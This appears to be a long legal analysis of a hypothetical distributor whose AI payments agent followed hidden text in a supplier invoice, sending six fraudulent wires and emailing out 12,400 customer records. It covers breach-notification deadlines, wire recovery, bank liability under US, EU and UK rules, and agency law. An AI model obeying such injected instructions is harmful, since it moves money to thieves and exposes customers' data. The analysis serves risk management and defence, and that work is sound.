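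In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA aimed to finish the detailed rule in September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still not final on 4 September, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) discussed how it might change.

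Under the proposed rule, coverage would depend mainly on a company's sector and size. An office furniture distributor would probably not be covered, but a large food distributor might be. Companies in the sectors it covers should check whether CISA has since issued the final rule and when it takes effect.

### The distributor's calendar

Suppose the distributor notices the missing money at 9:00 on a Monday and finds the email with the customer records within the hour. The distributor sells to people in the EU but has no office there.

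| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Record when staff found the email and who found it. Ask the platform provider what it saw and when. Notify the insurer. |
| 1 | Sort the 12,400 people by country and state. Check what the EU records contain. |
| 3 | By about 10:00 on Thursday, send a first notification to the data protection authority in each EU country where affected people live. Leave the cause open if necessary. |
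| Soon after day 3 | Write to the 2,100 people in the EU if the risk to them is high. |
| 30 | Finish notifying the 3,900 Californians and everyone in other states with a 30-day limit. Notify the New York authorities if any New Yorkers are affected. |
| 45 | Send the sample notice to California's Attorney General, if the letters went out on day 30. An earlier mailing brings this deadline forward. |
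| When results arrive | Update the EU notifications with the findings of the replay and any corrected numbers. |

A company with an EU headquarters can usually deal with one lead authority. Without an EU establishment, the distributor has to notify the authority in each country where affected customers live, and appointing a representative in one country does not change this. If its 2,100 customers live in nine countries, it must send nine notifications by Thursday morning.

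The simplest plan would be to send all 10,300 US letters together, well before day 30. But some states require earlier notice to their own authorities. Vermont's attorney general, for example, must receive a preliminary notice within 14 business days of discovery. Many states also require notice to the credit reporting agencies after a large breach.

California requires notification letters to explain what happened, what information was involved and what the recipient can do. Because the leak exposed Social Security numbers, the distributor would probably also have to offer at least 12 months of free identity theft protection. The law requires only a general description of the incident, so the distributor can write that an attacker caused an automated system to send out customer records. It should not call the leak a software error before the investigation is finished.

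### What regulators have seen so far

No publicly known breach notification has yet involved a hijacked agent. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes the closest example, announced in Spain in September 2026. The affected organisation told the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, that an AI agent had scanned files for weaknesses, logged in to its network, and used a flaw in an application to alter personal data and reach invoices. The agent belonged to the attacker, so this was a conventional intrusion carried out by new means. The AEPD cautioned that the account came from the organisation's notification and needed further analysis.

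Companies may have reported some hijacks to regulators as phishing or unauthorised access, and those reports would not be included in any count of AI incidents.

In its guidance, the AEPD tells organisations to include agents in their incident procedures and breach reporting. It also adopts a "rule of 2", which regulators can apply when they read a notification. The rule forbids a combination much like the lethal trifecta, except that the third element is any automatic action without human supervision. The distributor's agent breaks this rule, so a notification that describes the agent honestly could lead a regulator to ask about the distributor's security as well as the leak.

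### Penalties for late notice

A company that stays silent because of that prospect can add a second violation to the first. The EDPB notes that authorities can punish a failure to notify separately from inadequate security. The maximum GDPR fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The distributor's maximum would be €10 million, because 2% of its revenue is only $1.2 million.

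Actual fines for lateness have been much smaller. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into revealing their logins and accessed the data of more than 4,000 customers. An EU authority could also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

In New York, a company that knowingly or recklessly fails to notify people can face a civil penalty of up to $20 per missed notice, up to a total of $250,000. The hospital group Presence Health paid $475,000 under HIPAA in 2017 after reporting a breach affecting 836 people about a month late. People whose data leaked may also claim compensation, even if the company met its deadlines.

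A decision to hide the leak would be much harder for the distributor to defend than a first report that it later has to correct. Uber hid a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people for about a year and paid US states $148 million to settle claims over it. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

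## Recovering the payments

The attacker's six wires took $288,000 from the distributor's account, and the bank recalled $90,000. Whether the bank has to refund the other $198,000 depends mainly on what it and the distributor had agreed about checking payment orders. An individual whose agent made the same payments would have different rights, as would a customer in Europe.

### The first hours

In a recall, the distributor's bank asks each receiving bank to return the money. The receiving bank can block whatever is still in the account while it investigates. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states have adopted, a customer can cancel a wire freely only until the next bank accepts it. After that, that bank normally has to agree, and it will often want a promise to cover its losses in case the account holder objects. The distributor's $90,000 might be one untouched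 wire of $48,000 and $42,000 left over from another.

The distributor should also report the theft to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center on the same day, because an FBI team contacts receiving banks directly. In 2024, the team acted on 3,020 complaints involving about $848 million, and banks froze about $562 million, or 66%. The team chose which cases to pursue, so an average victim should expect less. For wires sent abroad, FBI guidance has set a minimum of $50,000 and a limit of 72 hours. Each of the distributor's wires was under $50,000, so it should report them together as one fraud of $288,000.

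| Payment | Chance of getting it back | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Fair in the first hours, then falls quickly | A recall and an FBI report before the money moves on |
| Card | Often good, because the card issuer can reverse a payment through a chargeback | Disputing it within the card network's time limit, often 120 days |
| Instant payment | Poor, because the money arrives in seconds and the payer cannot cancel it | A receiving bank that freezes the account |
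| Cryptocurrency | Poor, because nobody can normally reverse a transfer on a public ledger | An exchange or token issuer that freezes the coins |

In the Grok theft, most of the money came back only because the attacker returned it.

The distributor should tell its bank that an outsider caused the company's system to issue six payment orders that the company had not approved. Saying "Our agent paid the wrong people" would be less accurate, because it sounds like an authorized payment made by mistake.

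### Who bears the loss on a US business wire

Article 4A of the UCC governs business wires, and California has its own version in its Commercial Code. Sections 4A-202 to 4A-204 divide the loss between a bank and its customer in four steps:

1. *Authorization.* The customer bears the loss if it authorized the order or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency", in the words of the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, which reproduces that state's version.
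2. *Security procedure.* An unauthorized order still binds the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable way to verify orders. The bank must prove that it followed this procedure, acted in good faith, and obeyed any written instruction from the customer restricting the orders it could accept.
3. *Exception for outside causes.* Even then, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got in through its own systems.
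4. *Refund.* If the order was unauthorized and the bank fails at step 2 or the customer succeeds at step 3, the bank must refund the payment with interest.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, what the bank knew of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. According to the New York text on CounselStack, a legal database, a weaker procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in a record to be bound by the resulting payment orders.

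Three cases about stolen passwords show how courts apply these tests. In 2009, thieves used the login details of Patco Construction, a company in Maine, to send $588,851 from its account. Its bank blocked or recovered $243,407. The bank's software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank reviewed the scores or called Patco. The bank also asked security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. In 2012, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

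Thieves stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, in 2010. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it, but the company had declined in writing. In 2014, a different appeals court ruled that Choice Escrow had to bear the whole loss.

A bank with a reasonable security procedure can still be liable for fraudulent payments if it cannot prove good faith. In 2009, an employee of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, entered the company's login details on a fake bank page, and thieves sent 93 payment orders in a day. A federal judge found that the company's bank, Comerica, had a reasonable security procedure. But after a trial in 2011, he ordered Comerica to repay about $561,000 because it could not prove that it had processed so many unusual payments in good faith.

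### The distributor's claim against its bank

The bank would first argue that the distributor authorized the wires by letting its agent send any payment under $50,000. The distributor would reply that it had authorized the payment of genuine invoices, not orders from a thief. That dispute depends on whether the agent's act counts as the distributor's own. But if the bank's security procedure was sound, the distributor probably bears the loss either way, because step 2 covers unauthorized orders too.

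The agent used valid credentials and passed every check. If the distributor had refused confirmation calls because they would slow the agent down, the distributor's case would closely resemble Choice Escrow's. It would have a better claim if the bank's software had flagged six equal payments to new accounts and nobody had called. The small size of the payments would not necessarily excuse the bank, because six identical amounts just under a known limit are suspicious in themselves.

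The bank's knowledge of the agent could also matter. Suppose the bank confirms new payees by emailing a code. An employee would have to read the email and might notice the fraud, but a hijacked agent with access to the mailbox could enter the code itself. If the bank knew software was sending the orders, the distributor could argue that the bank should have offered a check the agent could not complete alone, such as a phone call to a named employee. That argument is weak if the distributor never told the bank about the agent.

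The exception at step 3 is unlikely to help the distributor. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 62A.4A-203*, a typical version, rules out a refund if the order came from a person who "obtained access to transmitting facilities of the customer", even if the customer was not at fault. The distributor's agent is probably part of its transmitting facilities, the equipment it uses to send payment orders. The exception mainly protects customers when the weakness was at the bank, for example when a bank employee leaks a code. The distributor's own replay would help the bank, because it traced the wires to hidden text in an invoice the distributor had received.

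The distributor could argue that the attacker only sent it a document and never obtained access to anything. But to sue the attacker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it would have to argue that he did gain access, and the bank's lawyers would point out the contradiction. No published decision is known to apply these sections to a hijacked agent, so the meaning of "access" is unsettled here too.

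A written limit given to the bank before the theft would have been more useful. If the distributor had instructed the bank to send no more than $100,000 a day, the bank should have stopped after two wires, or $96,000. It could not have relied on its security procedure to charge the distributor for the other four wires, worth $192,000. The $50,000 limit in the agent's settings gives no such protection unless the bank agreed to enforce it.

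The distributor should object to the payments in writing at once. Under Article 4A, a customer who does not object within a year of the bank's notice of the payment loses the claim, and can lose interest on a refund much sooner. Some account agreements set shorter periods.

Suits against receiving banks are hard to win. The attacker's payment orders might name a real supplier but give the attacker's account number. Under section 4A-207, a receiving bank can generally rely on the number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. Studco, a building-products company, received fake payment instructions and sent more than $550,000 to a fraudster's account at a Virginia credit union. The credit union's software had produced warnings about mismatched names, but nobody had read them. A trial court ruled for Studco, but a federal appeals court reversed in 2025 because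 unread warnings were not actual knowledge.

### US consumers

Federal law gives consumers much stronger protection than it gives businesses for most electronic payments, though not for wires. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50, and carelessness does not raise that limit.

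An important exception covers transfers by a "person" to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's authority is over. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to initiate transfers. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, for example, a consumer who gives a family member a card is liable for everything the family member spends, even if it is more than the consumer allowed.

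Suppose someone gives a shopping agent access to a bank account, and hidden text on a product page makes the agent send $900 to a thief. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the division of risk between customers and banks as largely settled. It says that people who share their credentials with someone else, or with an AI agent, bear the resulting losses unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. On this reading, the consumer would bear the $900 loss if neither exception applied.

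However, Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. The bank could argue that the company running the agent is an organization and that the consumer furnished the access code to it. That argument is stronger when the agent makes a mistake than when a thief hijacks it, because the thief is also a person, had no authority, and never received the code from the consumer. If a court treats the thief as having initiated the transfer, the exception does not apply and the bank has to refund the $900.

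Other specialists consider the matter unsettled. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned banks that AI tools could "dramatically increase" their liability under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association concluded in a white paper that existing consumer rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Goodwin's reading fits an agent that overspends, but it does not adequately address hijacking, where the consumer gave the thief nothing.

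### Credit cards

Credit cards are usually safer for the payer. A US cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and often nothing under the card networks' own policies. The limit also protects business cardholders, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. Authority is broader for credit cards than under Regulation E because it includes apparent authority, the impression of permission that a cardholder gives to others. Goodwin argues that apparent authority could cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

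Cardholders can also dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Gift cards that a hijacked agent buys for a thief are harder to dispute, because the merchant may have delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin notes that when a dispute succeeds, the merchant, rather than the card issuer, usually bears the loss.

### The European Union

The law firm Ashurst explains that under PSD2, the EU's current payment directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may owe up to €50 when someone misuses a lost or stolen card or code, but bears the whole loss if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A business can agree to less protection, including on who must prove authorisation, so a German company in the distributor's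 position would need to check its bank contract.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must supply two of three things: something only they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, this produces an authentication code that must be specific to the amount and payee. If a person checks those details on a separate phone, a hijacked agent could not redirect the payment unnoticed. But business payment systems that run without a person at each step can qualify for an exemption, and an accounts-payable agent is likely to use such a system.

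A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. The Council of the EU's April 2026 text contains several provisions that would help the victim of a hijack:

- A payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent.
- A record that the payer passed authentication is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation or gross negligence.
- A bank must suspend a payment when it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If it fails to do so, the payer bears no loss unless the payer committed fraud.
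- The payer also bears no loss if a bank applied an exemption from strong authentication, again unless the payer committed fraud.

The first provision fits a hijack well, because the attacker is a third party who never had the user's consent. A bank could object that the agent initiated the payment and that the user had consented to the agent. It could also argue that the user was grossly negligent in giving payment access to an agent that reads documents from strangers. The bank would have to support that claim with evidence, and the number of businesses already using such agents would weaken its case. According to the text, different rules may apply to businesses, which are usually better able to judge the risk of fraud.

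Consumers have a separate right to a refund when a fraudster tricks them by posing as their bank. This right would fit most hijacks poorly, because the attacker deceives the agent rather than the consumer and may pose as a supplier.

The company running the agent could share the loss. Ashurst asks whether such a company needs a licence as a payment initiation service provider, a business that places orders with a customer's bank on the customer's behalf. Under the Council's text, a licensed provider must prove, for its own part of the process, that a payment was authorised. If it is liable for an unauthorised payment, it must also compensate the bank that refunded the customer.

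None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still had to hold a second vote. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban expected companies to have to comply from the first half of 2028 if the EU published the regulation by the end of 2026.

### The United Kingdom

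UK law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, under rules similar to PSD2's. Since October 2024, a second scheme has covered people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer themselves. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The scheme protects consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so a company of the distributor's size would not qualify. The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier.

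A hijacked payment might not qualify for a refund under either set of rules. A bank might say that the consumer authorised the payment by authorising the agent, which would rule out a refund for an unauthorised payment. It might then refuse a claim under the fraud scheme because nobody had deceived the consumer, who never saw the hidden text. The consumer's best answer is probably that they consented to the agent shopping for them, which did not include placing a thief's order.

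The government has acknowledged the problem but not resolved it. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). HM Treasury then asked, in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. It also plans to remove the strong authentication rules from legislation so that the regulator can write more flexible ones. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives an example close to the distributor's, in which an agent is told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Until new rules arrive, banks and courts have to decide what such a standing instruction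 authorises.

### What a signed mandate proves

Technology and payment companies are building systems that record these instructions. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), AP2 stores the user's conditions, such as a price limit, a preferred merchant or a requirement that the purchase be refundable, in a digitally signed "mandate". Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the terms have not changed since the mandate was signed.

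In the version Google announced, a user who is present signs the final basket, including the items and price. A user who will be away signs the conditions in advance, and the agent later chooses a purchase that meets them. A hijack is more dangerous in the second case, because nobody sees the final payment before it goes out.

AP2 was designed for purchases, not for a company's wire transfers. But suppose the distributor's bank had accepted similar mandates:

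| Terms the distributor signed | Do the attacker's wires comply? | Whom the mandate helps |
|---|---|---|
| Pay this invoice, for this amount, to this account | No | The distributor |
| Pay suppliers on the approved list, up to $50,000 each | No, if the attacker's accounts are not on the list | The distributor |
| Pay incoming invoices under $50,000 | Arguably yes | The bank |

A valid signature shows what the user agreed to, not whether the agent read a genuine invoice or why it chose an account. A broad mandate could therefore leave the distributor worse off in a dispute than having no mandate. The protection also fails if the agent can add suppliers to the approved list, or if it holds the signing key and can create mandates. A company should keep both the list and the key outside the agent's control.

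The card networks have similar programmes. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own token, a substitute for the card number that the network can recognise and block. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. A platform that ignored those limits could face penalties from Visa. Even if a platform follows the rules, a customer can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the customer gave it.

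Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no dispute rules specific to agents. A cardholder whose agent was hijacked would therefore file an ordinary fraud dispute, and the platform's record of the cardholder's instructions could help either side. Users have good reason to keep their own copy of those instructions, since they may next make a claim against the platform.

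## Whether the agent's act counts as the deployer's act

Parties other than the distributor's bank could also treat the agent's acts as the distributor's own. A seller might demand payment for goods that a hijacked agent ordered, and the 12,400 people whose records leaked might say that the distributor itself sent their data to a thief.

The question matters more for contracts than for other claims. If an order counts as the distributor's act, the distributor generally owes the price, no matter how careful it was. Someone who sues over leaked records usually also has to prove that the distributor was at fault, unless the law makes the distributor vicariously liable for the agent.

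### The rules for human representatives

US courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. In the Restatement, the "principal" is the person on whose behalf a legal agent acts. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces several of the Restatement's tests. The last column below covers a hypothetical case in which the invoice deceived a human clerk.

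| Rule | Test | If a deceived clerk had sent the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act | Arguable, because the distributor told the clerk to pay invoices but not to pay a thief |
| Apparent authority | A third party reasonably believes that someone has authority, because of what the principal has said or done | The bank could point to the clerk's job and login |
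| Ratification | The principal accepts the act afterwards, knowing the important facts | No, because the distributor objected at once |
| Scope of employment | An employee commits a wrong while doing assigned work, rather than pursuing a separate course that serves no purpose of the employer | Within it, because the clerk was trying to do the job |

Apparent authority depends on what the principal did, so a convincing message from the agent is not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses a man who used a Recovery Express email address to order scrap railcars. He shared an office with the company. His cheque for $115,757 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. In 2006, a federal court ruled that the email address alone did not give the seller good reason to think he could buy railcars for the company.

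Suppose hidden text made the distributor's agent email a seller an order for 400 laptops, for delivery to the attacker. Under that ruling, the distributor's email address alone would not bind it to the order. The seller would have a better case if it had filled the agent's earlier orders. A spending limit in the agent's settings would then do little to protect the distributor, because the seller could not see it. A court reached a similar result in 1917, when Thomas Edison's record company had privately restricted what its representative could promise singers. The court allowed the singers to rely on the terms usual in their trade.

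Ratification is easier to avoid. If the distributor received some of the laptops and used them after reading the execution log, a court could treat the order as the distributor's own. To avoid this, the distributor should reject the order and offer to return the goods.

### Why software is not a legal agent

A legal agent must be a person, which in law includes companies and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. Software cannot hold rights or owe duties, so comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement says a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

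DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares such a program to a typewriter or fax machine. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", a private errand unconnected with the job, but DeMott says a malfunctioning program is not comparable to that employee.

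The comment's description of programs begins with "at present", and Powell argues in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that it should now be revised. He says the Restatement was written with simple automated programs in mind, whereas autonomous systems can operate in unstructured settings and respond to events that nobody anticipated. He would recognise these systems as persons, either directly or indirectly through limited liability companies that they control.

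Treating the agent as a legal person would do little for the distributor's customers, because they could sue the agent but it would have no money to pay them. Personhood might even help the distributor, which could argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. No US court is known to have accepted software as a legal person in this sense.

### The agent as a tool

Treating the agent as a tool has the advantage of simplicity. The business chooses the software, sets its permissions and keeps the profit, so it should answer for the results. Anyone dealing with the business does not have to find out how the software reached a decision.

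Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took this view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his position that a company does not make software responsible by letting it act. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports him saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also objected to describing agents in human terms, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid liability.

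Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but they suggest how the FTC may enforce existing law. His example also assumes that the owner gave the order, whereas in a hijack an outsider gives it. The Restatement attributes a program's acts to the person who *uses* it, and the distributor could argue that the attacker was using the agent when it sent the wire transfers.

On that argument, the agent resembles a stolen car, whose owner is not usually liable for the thief's driving merely because he owns it. But the agent never left the distributor's control, and when it read the invoice it was working on the clerk's request with the distributor's credentials. A closer comparison may be a machine that a stranger has tampered with while its owner keeps it running. That owner would find it harder to deny that he was using the machine.

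This argument would at least be consistent with the distributor's hacking claim against the attacker.

Even if the leak counts as the distributor's own act, the distributor is not liable for that reason alone. A driver whose brakes fail without warning still hit the pedestrian, but in an ordinary negligence claim he is liable only if he was careless.

### The agent as an employee

The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 that businesses should be vicariously liable for AI systems. Her proposal does not require the law to treat the software as a person. A business directs the system's work and benefits from it, and can spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance. The victim would not have to prove which decision inside a complicated system was careless.

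Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) rely less on employment law. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care. They also argue that a business should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human with software. If the distributor would be liable for a clerk who emailed out its customer list, it seems odd for it to avoid liability because it used software instead.

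A hijack makes the comparison with an employee harder to apply, because the result depends on what kind of employee the agent resembles:

- *A deceived employee still doing the job.* A clerk who pays a forged invoice is acting for the employer, so the employer remains responsible.
- *An employee serving someone else.* A clerk whom a thief has bribed is pursuing the thief's purposes, and the employer can often avoid vicarious liability.

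The UK Supreme Court held in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) that Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The court reasoned that he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

The distributor's agent treated the hidden text as a legitimate instruction, so it is closer to an employee who was deceived than to a disloyal one. But the usual test depends on what the employee intended, and according to Ayres and Balkin, software has no intentions. A court could instead consider whether each act resembles the agent's assigned work. The distributor might then be responsible for paying what looked like a supplier's invoice, but not for emailing the whole customer list to a stranger, even though the same hidden text caused both.

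Other scholars doubt that the law of human agents suits software. Kolt (2026) finds that agency law helps identify problems such as loyalty and discretion, but warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl (2026) also treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They would prevent many of those harms through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program may make of another. For example, a bank's API could reject a payment to an unapproved account, whatever instructions the agent had read.

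Kolt's objection is weaker against Lior's proposal than it first appears, because vicarious liability also puts pressure on the employer. A distributor liable for damages could still lower its agent's limits.

### Liability only for fault

On the remaining view, the deployer is liable for a victim's loss only if it was careless, for example in giving the agent too much access. On this view, the agent is neither an employee nor a tool whose every act its owner must pay for.

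The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, released its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's reasoning that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and that an AI tool is not a person. Contract law and negligence will therefore settle most claims.

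The Taskforce allows two ways around this. An employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee's careless use of AI, so the distributor might answer for a clerk who had ignored a warning about the invoice. Some duties are also "non-delegable", which means that a party stays responsible for them no matter who or what does the work. For example, a hospital has a non-delegable duty to treat patients safely, so if an AI system harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in using the system. English law does not generally treat the duty to keep a customer database secure as non-delegable.

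English courts do not have to follow *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, though they will probably find it persuasive. The statement covers "non-deliberate" harms. A hijacker acts deliberately, but the deployer's part in a hijack is normally unintended.

Supporters of fault-based liability can argue that it is unfair to make a careful business pay for a stranger's crime. Nobody can yet prevent every prompt injection, so beyond a certain point more care would make little difference. Lior's side can reasonably answer that if some hijacks are unavoidable, the deployer has chosen to run that risk for profit, while the people in its database had no choice. Automatic liability might lead the deployer to use agents for fewer tasks or give them access to less data, even when a court would not call its current arrangements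 careless.

Existing law in both countries sides mostly with the fault-based view on leaked records. It is closer to the tool view on contracts.

### Contracts made by a hijacked agent

Almost every US state, including California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The Act would apply to the order for 400 laptops if the distributor and the seller had agreed to deal electronically. It does not govern the distributor's wire transfers, which fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code.

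| Section of UETA | Rule | Application to the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the terms | The distributor cannot escape merely because no employee saw the order |
| 9 | A record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked | The seller points to the distributor's agent and mail server, and the distributor replies that the attacker made the order |
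| 10 | Special rules cover some errors in transmission and some errors by individuals, and the ordinary law of mistake covers the rest | Ordinary mistake law probably decides |

The official comments to section 9 treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts. This helps an honest seller, but the comments were written in 1999 for programs that followed fixed rules. Under section 9, courts must also consider the surrounding circumstances when deciding a record's effect.

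Section 10 lets a party avoid an error that the other side would have caught by following an agreed security procedure. That rule covers changes or errors in transmission, but the hidden text took effect before the distributor's system sent anything. Section 10 also protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. The distributor is not an individual, and its own agent placed the order.

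Under ordinary US contract law, a party can sometimes cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake, particularly if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. In 2001, the California Supreme Court let a car dealer out of a sale at a misprinted price even though the buyer had not known of the error. The distributor could cite that case, and the seller would answer that a company that lets software place orders has accepted the risk.

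An attacker who writes the injection and then tries to enforce the resulting deal has a much weaker claim, because he knows that the business did not intend the offer and so cannot reasonably rely on it. In December 2023, a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, but he did not get the car.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has effect only where a country enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The distributor could object that it used its agent to pay invoices, not to buy laptops.

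The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller that had no reason for suspicion could therefore enforce the order, but it might not be able to if this was a first order for 400 laptops from an unknown company, with delivery to a private flat.

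In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a mistake in trades between two computer programs. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left it with very few orders. B2C2, a trading company, had set its program to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when it lacked enough market data. Quoine's software then exchanged other customers' bitcoin for B2C2's ether at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

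Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 could not enforce them. The judges disagreed by four to one. Because the programs had followed fixed rules, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew between writing his program and the time of the trades. He had not expected anyone to trade at a mistaken price. Jonathan Mance dissented, concluding that an honest trader who discovered the trades would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

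The majority's test does not suit language models well, because no programmer chooses a model's response to a particular order. If another company's agent had accepted the laptop order, there might be no human whose knowledge a court could examine, but the court could still answer Mance's question.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required passengers to apply before travelling, so Air Canada refused the refund.

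British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal said it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It described Air Canada's argument as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a BBC report that attributes that phrase to the airline itself.

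The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case is often cited as proof that a company answers for whatever its AI says, but the finding depended on that lack of care. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind courts.

No outsider had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot. If someone had planted the false fare in a page the chatbot read, Moffatt could still have said that he reasonably trusted the airline's own website. But if Air Canada had taken sensible precautions against tampering, it could then have argued that it had used reasonable care.

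### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, and says he received only rejections. One came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims continue. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates. The court saw no reason to treat delegating that job to software differently from delegating it to people. It said that such a distinction could let employers hand over hiring decisions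 to a tool and leave applicants with little recourse.

On the court's theory, the liable party is Workday, which is a company and therefore a legal person, so the order is consistent with the Restatement. Some summaries instead say the court treated the software as a legal agent. For example, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that Workday's tools "could function as the employer's agent".

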